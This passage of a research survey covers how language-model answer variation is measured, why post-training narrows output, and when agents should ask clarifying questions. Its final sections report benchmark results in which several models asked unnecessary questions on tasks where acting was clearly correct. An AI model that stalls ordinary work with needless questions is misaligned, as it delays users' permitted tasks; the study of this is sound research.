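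It is hard to tell which questions are ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy was only 54% likely to rank an ambiguous AmbigQA question above an unambiguous one. Rankings based on the model's internal activations did better, at 71% to 73%. So the amount of variation in a model's answers is almost no help in telling whether the variation comes from an ambiguous question or from uncertainty about the correct answer. Other methods use information that repeated responses don't provide.

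### Varying the question

Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" The model under test then answers the question with each clarification added. If $C$ is the clarification, the entropy of the pooled answers splits into

$$H(Y\mid x)=I(Y;C\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid x,C)\big]$$

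This is the earlier formula with clarifications in place of versions of the model, and the two parts swap meanings. If clarifying the question changes the answer, the original question was unclear, so the first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If the answers still vary after clarification, the model probably lacks the information to answer, so the second part estimates epistemic uncertainty.

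For example, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose the two films are equally likely to be the one the user means. Four imaginary models would give these results, in bits:

| Model | Answers for the 1967 film | Answers for the 2016 film | Total | Due to the unclear question | Remaining |
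|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holloway 100% | Johansson 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Holloway 90%, Johansson 10% | Holloway 30%, Johansson 70% | 0.971 | 0.296 | 0.675 |
| D | Johansson 100% | Johansson 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model C's pooled answers are 60% Holloway and 40% Johansson, which gives an entropy of 0.971. The entropy is 0.469 for the 1967 film and 0.881 for the 2016 film, an average of 0.675. The difference between the pooled entropy and this average is 0.296, which is the part due to the unclear question.

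Models A and B give the same answers to the original question, each naming Holloway half the time, so rerunning it cannot distinguish them. The clarifications can distinguish them because A has learned both casts, whereas B's answers are guesses.

The method depends on having good clarifications. When Hou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write them, the first part of the formula had a 72% chance of ranking an ambiguous AmbigQA question above an unambiguous one, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. With clarifications written by people, this rose to 90%. The model tested was GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are out of date.

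"Name one of the two main factions" is already clear, so clarifying it doesn't reduce the variation in answers. All of that variation ends up in the second part of the formula and counts as ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this part measures epistemic uncertainty only if unclear input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption is false when a prompt has multiple valid answers.

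### Showing the model an earlier answer

Iterative prompting, a method from 2024, is meant to work even when there is nothing to clarify. It puts an answer into the prompt and checks whether this changes the model's next output. According to Tomov and colleagues, the reasoning is that a model that has learned the answer is less likely to change it after a wrong one appears in the prompt.

In a simplified version with two rounds, let $y_1$ be the first answer and $y_2$ the answer the model gives after seeing $y_1$. The measure compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two answers were independent:

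$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}p(y_1,y_2)\log_2\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

If a model names the two factions equally often, regardless of the answer it has been shown, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25 and the result is 0 bits. If a model has no information about Naseby and repeats whatever answer it has been shown, two pairs have a probability of 0.5 each and the result is 1 bit. These results would separate the two Civil War questions perfectly.

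But a model that has learned both factions might respond to "Royalists" in the prompt by naming the other one. The second answer would then depend completely on the first, and the result would again be 1 bit. A model might also follow an answer in the prompt that contradicts what it has learned. Tomov and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that models ignore such answers when they have learned the correct ones, and cite research on how models handle conflicting information. In their tests, iterative prompting scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*, about the same as semantic entropy. The extra prompts provide new information, but interpreting it requires an assumption about how the model responds to being shown an answer.

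### Judging the responses instead of comparing them

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, drop the idea that responses should agree. They estimate the probability that a model gives an adequate response, meaning one that is plausible under some reasonable interpretation of the prompt. A judge marks each of $N$ sampled responses, with $a(x,y_n)=1$ for adequate and 0 for inadequate, and the estimate is

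$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a(x,y_n)$$

With ten responses to each of the Civil War questions, the new measure is 10/10 for the one about factions and 5/10 for the one about Naseby. The paper's example is "What is a date?", where a model might describe a fruit, a day of the year or a romantic meeting. Semantic entropy is equally high whether the responses are divided among these meanings or among several kinds of nonsense. The new measure is 1 for the valid meanings and 0 for the nonsense. It can also detect a consistent mistake, since a judge who knows the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" every time.

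The estimate was tested with OPT, a family of models from 2022, on questions about a given passage, ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, and next-word prediction. It predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. One test on 50 ambiguous questions replaced the automatic grouping behind semantic entropy with grouping by hand, and the estimate still did better, even though it used an automatic judge.

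The method requires a judge that can identify the correct answer. If a system has a judge that can identify who won the Battle of Naseby, it could use that judge to answer the question directly. The method is more attractive where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For the questions about passages, the judge could check answers against the passage. The judge was also Mistral Nemo, a newer model than the ones it was judging, so some of the improvement may reflect its greater ability.

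A model can score high without giving the user what they wanted. If it always answers "What is a date?" by describing the fruit, it scores 1 even if the user wanted to know about calendars. The score measures whether responses are reasonable given the prompt, so it can't show that the prompt is missing information. Semantic entropy might show this if the model varies its interpretation, so Ilia and Aziz suggest looking at both measures. When entropy is high, mostly adequate responses suggest valid variety, while mostly inadequate ones suggest ignorance.

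### Does an unclear question depend on who answers it?

Clarification ensembling measures no uncertainty of either kind for model D in the Jungle Book table, even though the question is as unclear as it was for model A and D is wrong about the 1967 film.

Tang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that such cases require two concepts. *World ambiguity* is the number of correct answers a question allows across its interpretations. *Model ambiguity* is the number of those answers a particular model can give. For the question about the snake, world ambiguity is 2 for everyone. Model ambiguity is 2 for A, which knows both casts, and 1 for D.

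They also object that earlier work rarely defines "clarification". They propose that a valid clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" fails the second requirement because it's about a different character. Clarifications that lead to the same answer count as one, however they are worded. By these rules, specifying the 1967 film is a valid clarification whichever model is answering. But clarification ensembling can detect the ambiguity only if the clarification brings out a second answer, and that depends on the model.

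One method finds the answers a given model can supply. The model makes several lists of every plausible answer, then writes a clarified question for each answer. It answers each clarified question repeatedly, and the method keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. Model D, for instance, would be unlikely to return to "Sterling Holloway".

The researchers compared this method with others on four models and three sets of questions. It recovered the answers best in seven of the 12 combinations, with the clearest advantage for smaller models. For GPT-5.5, on 100 questions with carefully checked answers, an adapted version of clarification ensembling scored 78 out of 100, against this method's 69. Most earlier methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance when "ambiguous" meant that the model itself could give at least two of the answers.

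The new check still can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a model has wrongly learned that some third actor voiced the snake in 1967, it will give that name every time.

Tang and colleagues argue that model ambiguity should determine how a model responds, so a model with only one valid answer should give it because it has no alternative to offer. But "Scarlett Johansson" would mislead a user who meant the 1967 film, whether or not the model could give another answer. A model might also be able to identify both films but give the cast of only one, in which case it could at least mention which film its answer refers to. The researchers acknowledge that their definition leaves this case out.

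World ambiguity is the better guide to what the user might have meant, while model ambiguity better indicates what the model can do about that ambiguity. The two can differ widely. On AmbigQA, more capable models could generally supply more of the correct answers, but even the best model fell well short of supplying all of them.

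## Measuring how much of the reasonable range a model gives

A model can vary its answers a lot and still leave out most of the reasonable ones. *Coverage* is the share of the reasonable responses to a prompt that a model gives over repeated or explicit requests. If $R$ is the set of reasonable responses and $M$ is the set of different responses the model gave, coverage is

$$\frac{|M\cap R|}{|R|}$$

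Suppose "Name a desert animal" has 20 reasonable answers, and in ten runs a model answers "camel" five times, "dromedary" twice, "scorpion" twice and "salmon" once. The model gave two of the 20, or 10% coverage, because a dromedary is a kind of camel and salmon don't live in deserts. Counting different words would give four answers, or 20%. Measuring coverage therefore requires judging whether each answer is reasonable and whether it differs from the others in more than wording, so that mistakes and rephrasings don't raise the score.

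### Reference lists and types of answer

The formula also needs $R$, and researchers rarely have a complete list of the reasonable responses. For a finite set they can borrow one. Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia's lists of people in six professions. They asked ten models to name a well-known member of each profession, or to write an article, bio, poem, story or quote, and ran each prompt 100 times. GPT-4o identified the main person in each response and checked anyone who wasn't on the list. (The check was necessary. Qwen 2.5, a small model, quoted Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.)

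| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | People the models named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |

These figures pool all ten models, so 6,000 responses about physicists produced only 70 names. The percentages depend heavily on the lists. The models named more composers than physicists, but coverage was lower for composers because Wikipedia lists nearly five times as many. Kirsten and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because the lists leave people out. But a list of 1,077 physicists probably also includes some whom a competent judge wouldn't call well-known, which would make coverage look too low. The omissions are more informative than the percentages. For example, no model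 ever named John Williams or Hans Zimmer as a well-known composer.

To study an infinite set of possible answers, Kirsten and colleagues gave each model nine mathematical problems, ten times each, and GPT-5 grouped the proofs by approach, using documented solutions as a guide. Asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models repeatedly gave only Euclid's proof. It shows that if you multiply any finite list of primes together and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Euclid's is one of 12 proofs on Wikipedia, or about 8%, but one of at least 200 in the mathematical literature, or at most 0.5%. Because the percentage depends on which source is used, the number of different proofs a model gives is more informative.

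Grouping also requires deciding how different two proofs must be to count separately. GPT-5 was told to ignore whether a proof was correct, so this experiment mostly skipped the first of the two judgments. The sorting seems reliable, since two of the researchers labelled 100 responses from the two experiments by hand and their final labels all matched the automatic ones.

### What a model gives by default and when pressed

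A model that always names Einstein when asked for a physicist may be able to name dozens of others or none. To find out, Kirsten and colleagues compared ordinary repeated requests with three ways of asking for different answers: starting a new conversation each time and listing the people already named as off limits, repeatedly asking "Can you suggest a different person?" in the same conversation, and requesting ten responses at once.

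Ten ordinary requests produced an average of 2.9 different valid names. Ten requests with exclusions produced 7.8, and ten turns of conversation produced 8.2. Requesting ten responses at once produced fewer names per model than exclusions or conversation, but more than ordinary requests.

The gap widened with more requests. When asked 100 times to name a well-known physicist, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same name every time. With earlier names excluded, it gave 97 different valid ones, more than all ten models together had given by default, so its narrow default clearly didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Smaller models had fewer valid alternatives to give, and 71% of the names that Qwen 2.5 produced under exclusions were invalid. Raising the temperature made little difference. At both 1.0 and 1.5, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, with different wording.

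### Benchmarks for open-ended prompts

Two benchmarks from 2025 made narrow output a prominent research topic. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts that invite different answers, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. It counts how many groups of equivalent responses a model produces. It also has a score that accounts for quality and gives less weight to later responses, on the assumption that a user who has read one response asks for another with probability $p$ (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). If $p$ is 0.8, 13% of users would see the tenth response. The models produced significantly less variety than human writers, and larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family.

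*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested models on 100 of them, with 50 responses per model. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen once produced the same motto word for word.

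These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how high two genuinely different answers would score. The paper's reference point was pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reference point, pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

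Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805. For time, 80.5% of the responses used a river as the metaphor. The responses contained 36 other comparisons, but most of these appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once.

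People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human sample to show whether models do so more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Comparing models with each other and with people

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, combine the two judgments in a measure they call diversity coverage. A model gives $B$ answers, software removes the repeats to leave a set $U$, and each remaining answer $a$ gets a quality rating $q(a)$. For an open-ended prompt, the score is

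$$\frac{\sum_{a\in U}q(a)}{B\,q_{\max}}$$

If a model gives four answers, and three get 8, 6 and 6 out of 10 while the fourth gets 0 because it repeats an earlier one, the model scores 20/40, or 50%.

In one study, researchers asked 18 open models to list as many answers as possible, up to 50. On simple questions with a finite answer set, such as naming a country in North America, the best model covered 96.9% of the answers. On 1,000 real user requests from NoveltyBench, the best single model scored 23.8%. Picking the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%, because different models did well on different requests. Using a program trained to predict the best model for each request raised the score to 26.3%.

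For open-ended requests, the measure compares a model's answers with 50 perfect ones, however many reasonable answers exist, so the 23.8% isn't the share of reasonable answers the model gave. The top scorer was one of the smallest models, with about a billion parameters. It gave 42.6 different answers on average to the test requests, so low quality ratings lowered its score far more than repetition did. The software that grouped the answers is also imperfect, and agreed with people on 79% of pairs in one test and 88% in another.

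Another approach uses human responses as the reference. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, split a collection of human responses into a reference sample and a comparison sample of equal size. A model covers a reference response if at least one of the model's responses is within a set distance of it in embedding space. Suppose four people suggest using a rope to "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four. Unlike a count of names, this measure gives more weight to ideas that many people have.

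These are the averages for five open models at temperature 1:

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by the other human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| List words with unrelated meanings | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Write Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The gap was widest for unusual human responses. In the fan fiction, for instance, characters from outside the Harry Potter books appeared more often in the passages that one model missed. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 cut average coverage to between 0.21 and 0.40. Each model added to the pool helped less than the one before.

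The five models are small and mostly date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The comparison is also between one model and many people, and a single person who answered hundreds of times would probably repeat themselves too. It is still useful when many people rely on the same model. Not every human response is reasonable, however, and a model can produce a good idea that nobody in the sample had.

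### Why the output is narrow

Developers train a base model on a large body of writing, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually includes fine-tuning on example responses, training on people's or models' preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Its Think version reasons before answering and its Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance between 16 responses, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

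| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost so much diversity early on because its training examples came from just two other models. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model on examples from more sources, and it recovered some of the lost diversity. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of examples differed in other ways and all the models came from one family. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that other families lose the most diversity during preference training, and that some models are more varied than they should be.

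Part of the loss of diversity is an improvement, because post-training removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on a test of whether models follow precise instructions, compared with 38% on basic Python tasks.

Another proposed cause is that the people who compare responses for preference training favour familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and reports finding it in preference datasets. A short calculation shows why it would matter. Under a standard formula for preference training, a response that had probability $p$ and gets reward $r$ ends up with a probability proportional to $p\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters consider all the responses equally good but add a bonus of $\alpha\ln p$ for familiarity. The new probability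 is then proportional to

$$p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha=\beta$, each probability is squared and rescaled. A model that named Einstein 50% of the time, Feynman 30% and Curie 20% would then name Einstein 66% of the time and Curie 11%. Better training methods wouldn't prevent this, because the bias is in the ratings. But the bias can't directly explain Think's losses, most of which came before preference training.

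Some habits have a more specific source. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Other habits probably come from people. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even base models favour 37 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, as people do.

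### What asking for several answers recovers

Separate runs don't share context, so each tends to produce the model's most likely answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in the context, so it can avoid repeating them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for several answers, all at once or one after another, produced more diverse answers than separate runs, with comparable quality.

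Geng and colleagues confirmed in October 2026 that lists also work well with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Asking for a list often beat more elaborate methods, though it worked less well for long pieces such as stories. In their own method, the model lists options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting, and an external random number generator picks one. With 256 responses per prompt from Opus 4.8, this gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests, measured by the Vendi score on good-quality responses only. When Opus chose from its own lists instead, it picked options near the middle more often, and diversity fell by about half.

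Asking for originality is less effective than asking for several answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as "Write an original, memorable metaphor" and, in another prompt, asked the model to avoid whatever most models would write. These prompts raised embedding-based diversity, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could have been chance.

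Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a trained model can't by itself solve the problem. They tested only one such change, turning off the model's written reasoning, and it didn't restore diversity. They didn't test asking for lists, and the results from Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.8 show that a model with a narrow default can still give a wide range of answers on request.

### When variety is unwanted

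Users often don't want variety. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants "Canberra" every time, and someone who asks for a famous physicist may be happy with Einstein. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation is neither good nor bad in itself. It helps with brainstorming, but in factual answers it usually means error, and in safety rules it means unreliability. Kirsten and colleagues also accept that a standard answer is often appropriate, but they are more concerned about cases such as a class of students who all ask for an essay on a famous physicist and all get Einstein.

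Jain and colleagues reply that an evaluation should specify which differences count for each of their eight kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | None |
| Several correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | The answer |
| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | The outcome |
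| Problem with one solution | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | The viewpoint |

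Researchers tested the idea by asking models for five responses to each prompt. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for "different" or "diverse" responses led models to give about two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. Instructions written for each kind of task kept the three commercial models to a single answer on those questions, and still produced two or three different methods for maths problems.

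The categories also match what people notice. Eleven people who hadn't seen the categories judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. The judgments of models that used the categories had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority's, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. The study covered only 105 pairs and left out maths problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

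A related objection is that more variety means worse responses. Jain and colleagues found this trade-off when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model (a program trained to predict people's ratings). For GPT-4o, it nearly disappeared when they counted only relevant differences and graded each response against a checklist for its task. Reward models may rate unusual responses inaccurately. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings per response and found that reward models' scores matched those ratings less closely among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop was inevitable because there was less difference in quality to detect.

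A system has to identify the kind of task to apply the right standard. The commercial models identified it correctly about 85% of the time and the open ones about half the time. A single prompt can also call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The response should offer a range of treatments, but the facts about doses and drug interactions should be the same every time.

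## When different responses call for different actions

Suppose a homeowner asks a model ten times whether to repair or replace an old boiler. It recommends replacement four times because a new boiler would use less gas, replacement three times because spare parts are getting scarce, and repair three times because the fault is minor. Grouping the responses by meaning gives three answers and a semantic entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping them by recommended action gives seven responses for replacement and three for repair, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits. The homeowner may still care about the reasons, which the second grouping ignores.

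Similar texts can also recommend opposite actions, as "The boiler is worth repairing" and "The boiler isn't worth repairing" do.

Grouping by action matters even more when a program acts on the output and nobody reads it. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced model outputs through 40 open-source agent systems, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks. They found that 48% of the outputs could run as code or determine what the program did next, and 73% of those never reached a person.

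The grouping can determine whether a system commits to an answer. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune several versions of a model and group answers by meaning. The system gives an answer only if that answer's lowest probability across the versions is above every other answer's highest. Suppose one version gives "replace it to save gas" a probability of 0.5 and "replace it because parts are scarce" 0.2, another version gives them 0.2 and 0.5, and both give "repair it" 0.3. No answer passes the test. But if the two replacement answers are grouped as one action, replacement has a probability of 0.7 under both versions, and the system can recommend it.

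### The shared-action rule

A system doesn't always need to settle what a prompt leaves open. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for when it does. Let $\Gamma(p,f,C)$ be the set of acceptable actions, given people's preferences $p$, an objective $f$ for combining them, and constraints $C$ that the action must satisfy. If some preferences are missing, let $\text{Comp}(P)$ be all the complete sets of preferences that fit the prompt. With the objective fixed at $f^\star$, the shared actions are

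$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_{p\in\text{Comp}(P)}\Gamma(p,f^\star,C)$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the actions that are acceptable whatever the missing preferences are. If the objective is undetermined instead of the preferences, the intersection is taken over the possible objectives.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains any action, the system takes one. If $\mathcal{R}$ is empty but each possibility has an acceptable action, the system asks about the preference or objective that determines which action is acceptable. If no action satisfies the constraints, learning more about preferences won't help, so the system proposes the smallest permitted change to a constraint and an action that would then satisfy the constraints.

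Li and colleagues illustrate this with four residents choosing one of four apartments. The rankings are invented:

| Apartment | Rent | Commute (minutes) | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Sum of ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 36 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
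| 4 | 7,000 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the objective is to choose the apartment whose worst rank is best. Apartment 1 wins, because nobody ranks it below third. If the prompt omits whether Resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the system should choose it without asking. But if the prompt omits whether Resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, the system should ask, because apartment 2 would win if Resident 1 ranked apartment 1 last.

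Suppose the rankings are complete but the objective is unspecified. Apartment 4 has the lowest sum of ranks and the most first places, so if those are the only two possible objectives, the system should choose it. If minimising the worst rank is also a possible objective, apartment 1 is best by that measure, and no apartment is best under all three. Apartment 4 is still best under two of the three, but nobody has authorised a majority vote among objectives, so the system should ask which one to use.

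Finally, suppose the commute can be at most 18 minutes and the objective is again the worst rank. With a rent limit of 10,000, only apartment 3 qualifies, so the system should choose it. With a limit of 7,000, nothing qualifies. The system could propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 and taking apartment 3, or raising the commute limit to 52 minutes and taking apartment 4. The rule permits either because it doesn't specify how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth.

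The rule handles one unresolved question at a time, so it doesn't specify which to ask first when both a preference and the objective are missing. It also assumes that someone can answer, which isn't true when a scholarship committee can't decide between merit and need.

### What a question is worth

The shared-action rule ignores how likely each possibility is, how much a wrong action would cost and how much trouble it is to ask. A calculation of expected value includes all three. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the system can take one of three actions:

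| Action | Payoff under the first reading | Payoff under the second reading | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the system doesn't ask which reading is right, its best choice is C, with an expected payoff of 7. Once the user answers, the system can choose A or B accordingly and get 10 every time. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself lowers the payoff by less than 3.

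Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general version of this calculation. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the system gives to possibility $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the payoff of action $a$ if $\theta$ is true. The value of acting now is

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

and the value of question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

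where $b_y$ is the system's updated set of probabilities after answer $y$. The system asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

The shared-action rule gives a different result for this example if only optimal actions count as acceptable. A is optimal only under the first reading, B only under the second, and C under neither. Because no action is shared, the system must ask, however much asking reduces the user's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 5, the user ends up with 5 instead of the 7 that C would have provided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can rule out a compromise that other decision methods would select.

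This disagreement depends on what "acceptable" means. If the user would be happy with any payoff of at least 7, C is acceptable under both readings and the rule selects it. In most of Li and colleagues' tasks, only optimal actions count as acceptable, which makes the tasks easy to mark but means that an action that is good enough but not optimal is marked wrong.

When one action *is* optimal under every possibility, the two approaches agree. No answer could lead to a better action, so asking isn't worth even a little time or effort. This can be true even when the missing fact sounds important. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent plans a blend of candy using out-of-date ingredient prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about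 the price wouldn't have helped the agent earn more.

Asking can also be a waste if the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose that asking a question subtracts 1 from the full payoff of 10, and so does needing a correction. Asking first then yields 9. Going ahead with A yields 10 if the first reading is right and 9 if it isn't, an average of 9.6. Acting first is better because the user has to step in only 40% of the time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that includes possible corrections in its calculations and often calculated that asking had no advantage.

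That reasoning fails if the action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Corrections may also be less helpful than researchers assume. Tang and colleagues asked 19 people to respond to a planning agent's plans. The people knew facts that the agent lacked, but when a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the missing fact. When a language model without special tuning played the same role, 7% of its replies did this. Tests with simulated users can therefore make correcting an agent look easier than it is.

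A language model usually estimates the probabilities and payoffs in these calculations, and its estimates seem to be good enough to help. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a system that always asked.

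### Asking when there is no need

Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a question is necessary, using 4,320 tasks that involved choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects to people, or stable matching (pairing members of two groups so that no two people both prefer each other to their partners). The tasks come in matched pairs like the ones in the apartment example. The model should act in one task of each pair, and ask a question or propose changing a constraint in the other. Exact solvers computed the correct decisions, and the models had no tools.

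OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of tasks, and got both tasks right in 85.56% of pairs. The pair score is useful because a model that never acted could get half the tasks right but none of the pairs. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. It failed 14% of those tasks, but under 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a changed constraint. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks where it should have acted.

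In one such error, a person's preference between options 3 and 4 was missing. Depending on that preference, option 2 either won outright or tied with option 4. Option 2 was optimal in both cases, but Claude still asked about the missing preference.

Astra may ask some unnecessary questions because it fails to find the shared action. It was right on about 98% of the apartment and meeting tasks, which had at most eight options, but on only 81% of the allocation tasks, where eight people and eight objects allow 40,320 allocations. Its accuracy on allocation fell from 85% with four people to 77% with eight. But its accuracy on stable matching rose with size, from 91% to 96%, so search difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

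The instructions for formatting the reply mattered too. The original prompts were vague about what to put where. Astra correctly decided to propose a changed constraint in all 720 tasks that called for one, yet not one of these responses passed the automatic check of its contents, because they all left the field for the resulting action empty or missing. Li and colleagues then gave the models 2,160 of the tasks with three sets of instructions. The first was the original, the second described every field explicitly, and the third also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. These are the shares of pairs in which both decisions were right:

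| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.4% |
| Explicit fields | 89.2% | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| Explicit fields and evidence | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

For Astra, the share of responses with both the right decision and acceptable contents rose from 50.8% to 94.4% with explicit fields, and to 97.5% with evidence. The clearer instructions improved the decisions themselves, not just the contents of the fields. The checker could read all of Astra's responses under all three sets of instructions, so the improvement didn't come from fixing broken formatting.

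When the objective was open, the request for evidence raised Astra's accuracy from 94.3% to 100%. It probably helped because the rule mostly requires finding the best action under each possibility. A simple reminder that the model could ask questions or change constraints made little difference. Clarifying the instructions with explicit fields alone slightly lowered Astra's accuracy on tasks about constraints, from 91.4% to 89.7%.

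The benchmark's main limit is that it supplies the open possibilities in advance. The apartment prompt identifies the missing comparison, specifies that it is missing information rather than a tie, and lists asking as a possible decision. Someone who asks "Which apartment should we take?" usually won't mention that one resident hasn't given an opinion yet, so the system has to consider that possibility without being prompted.

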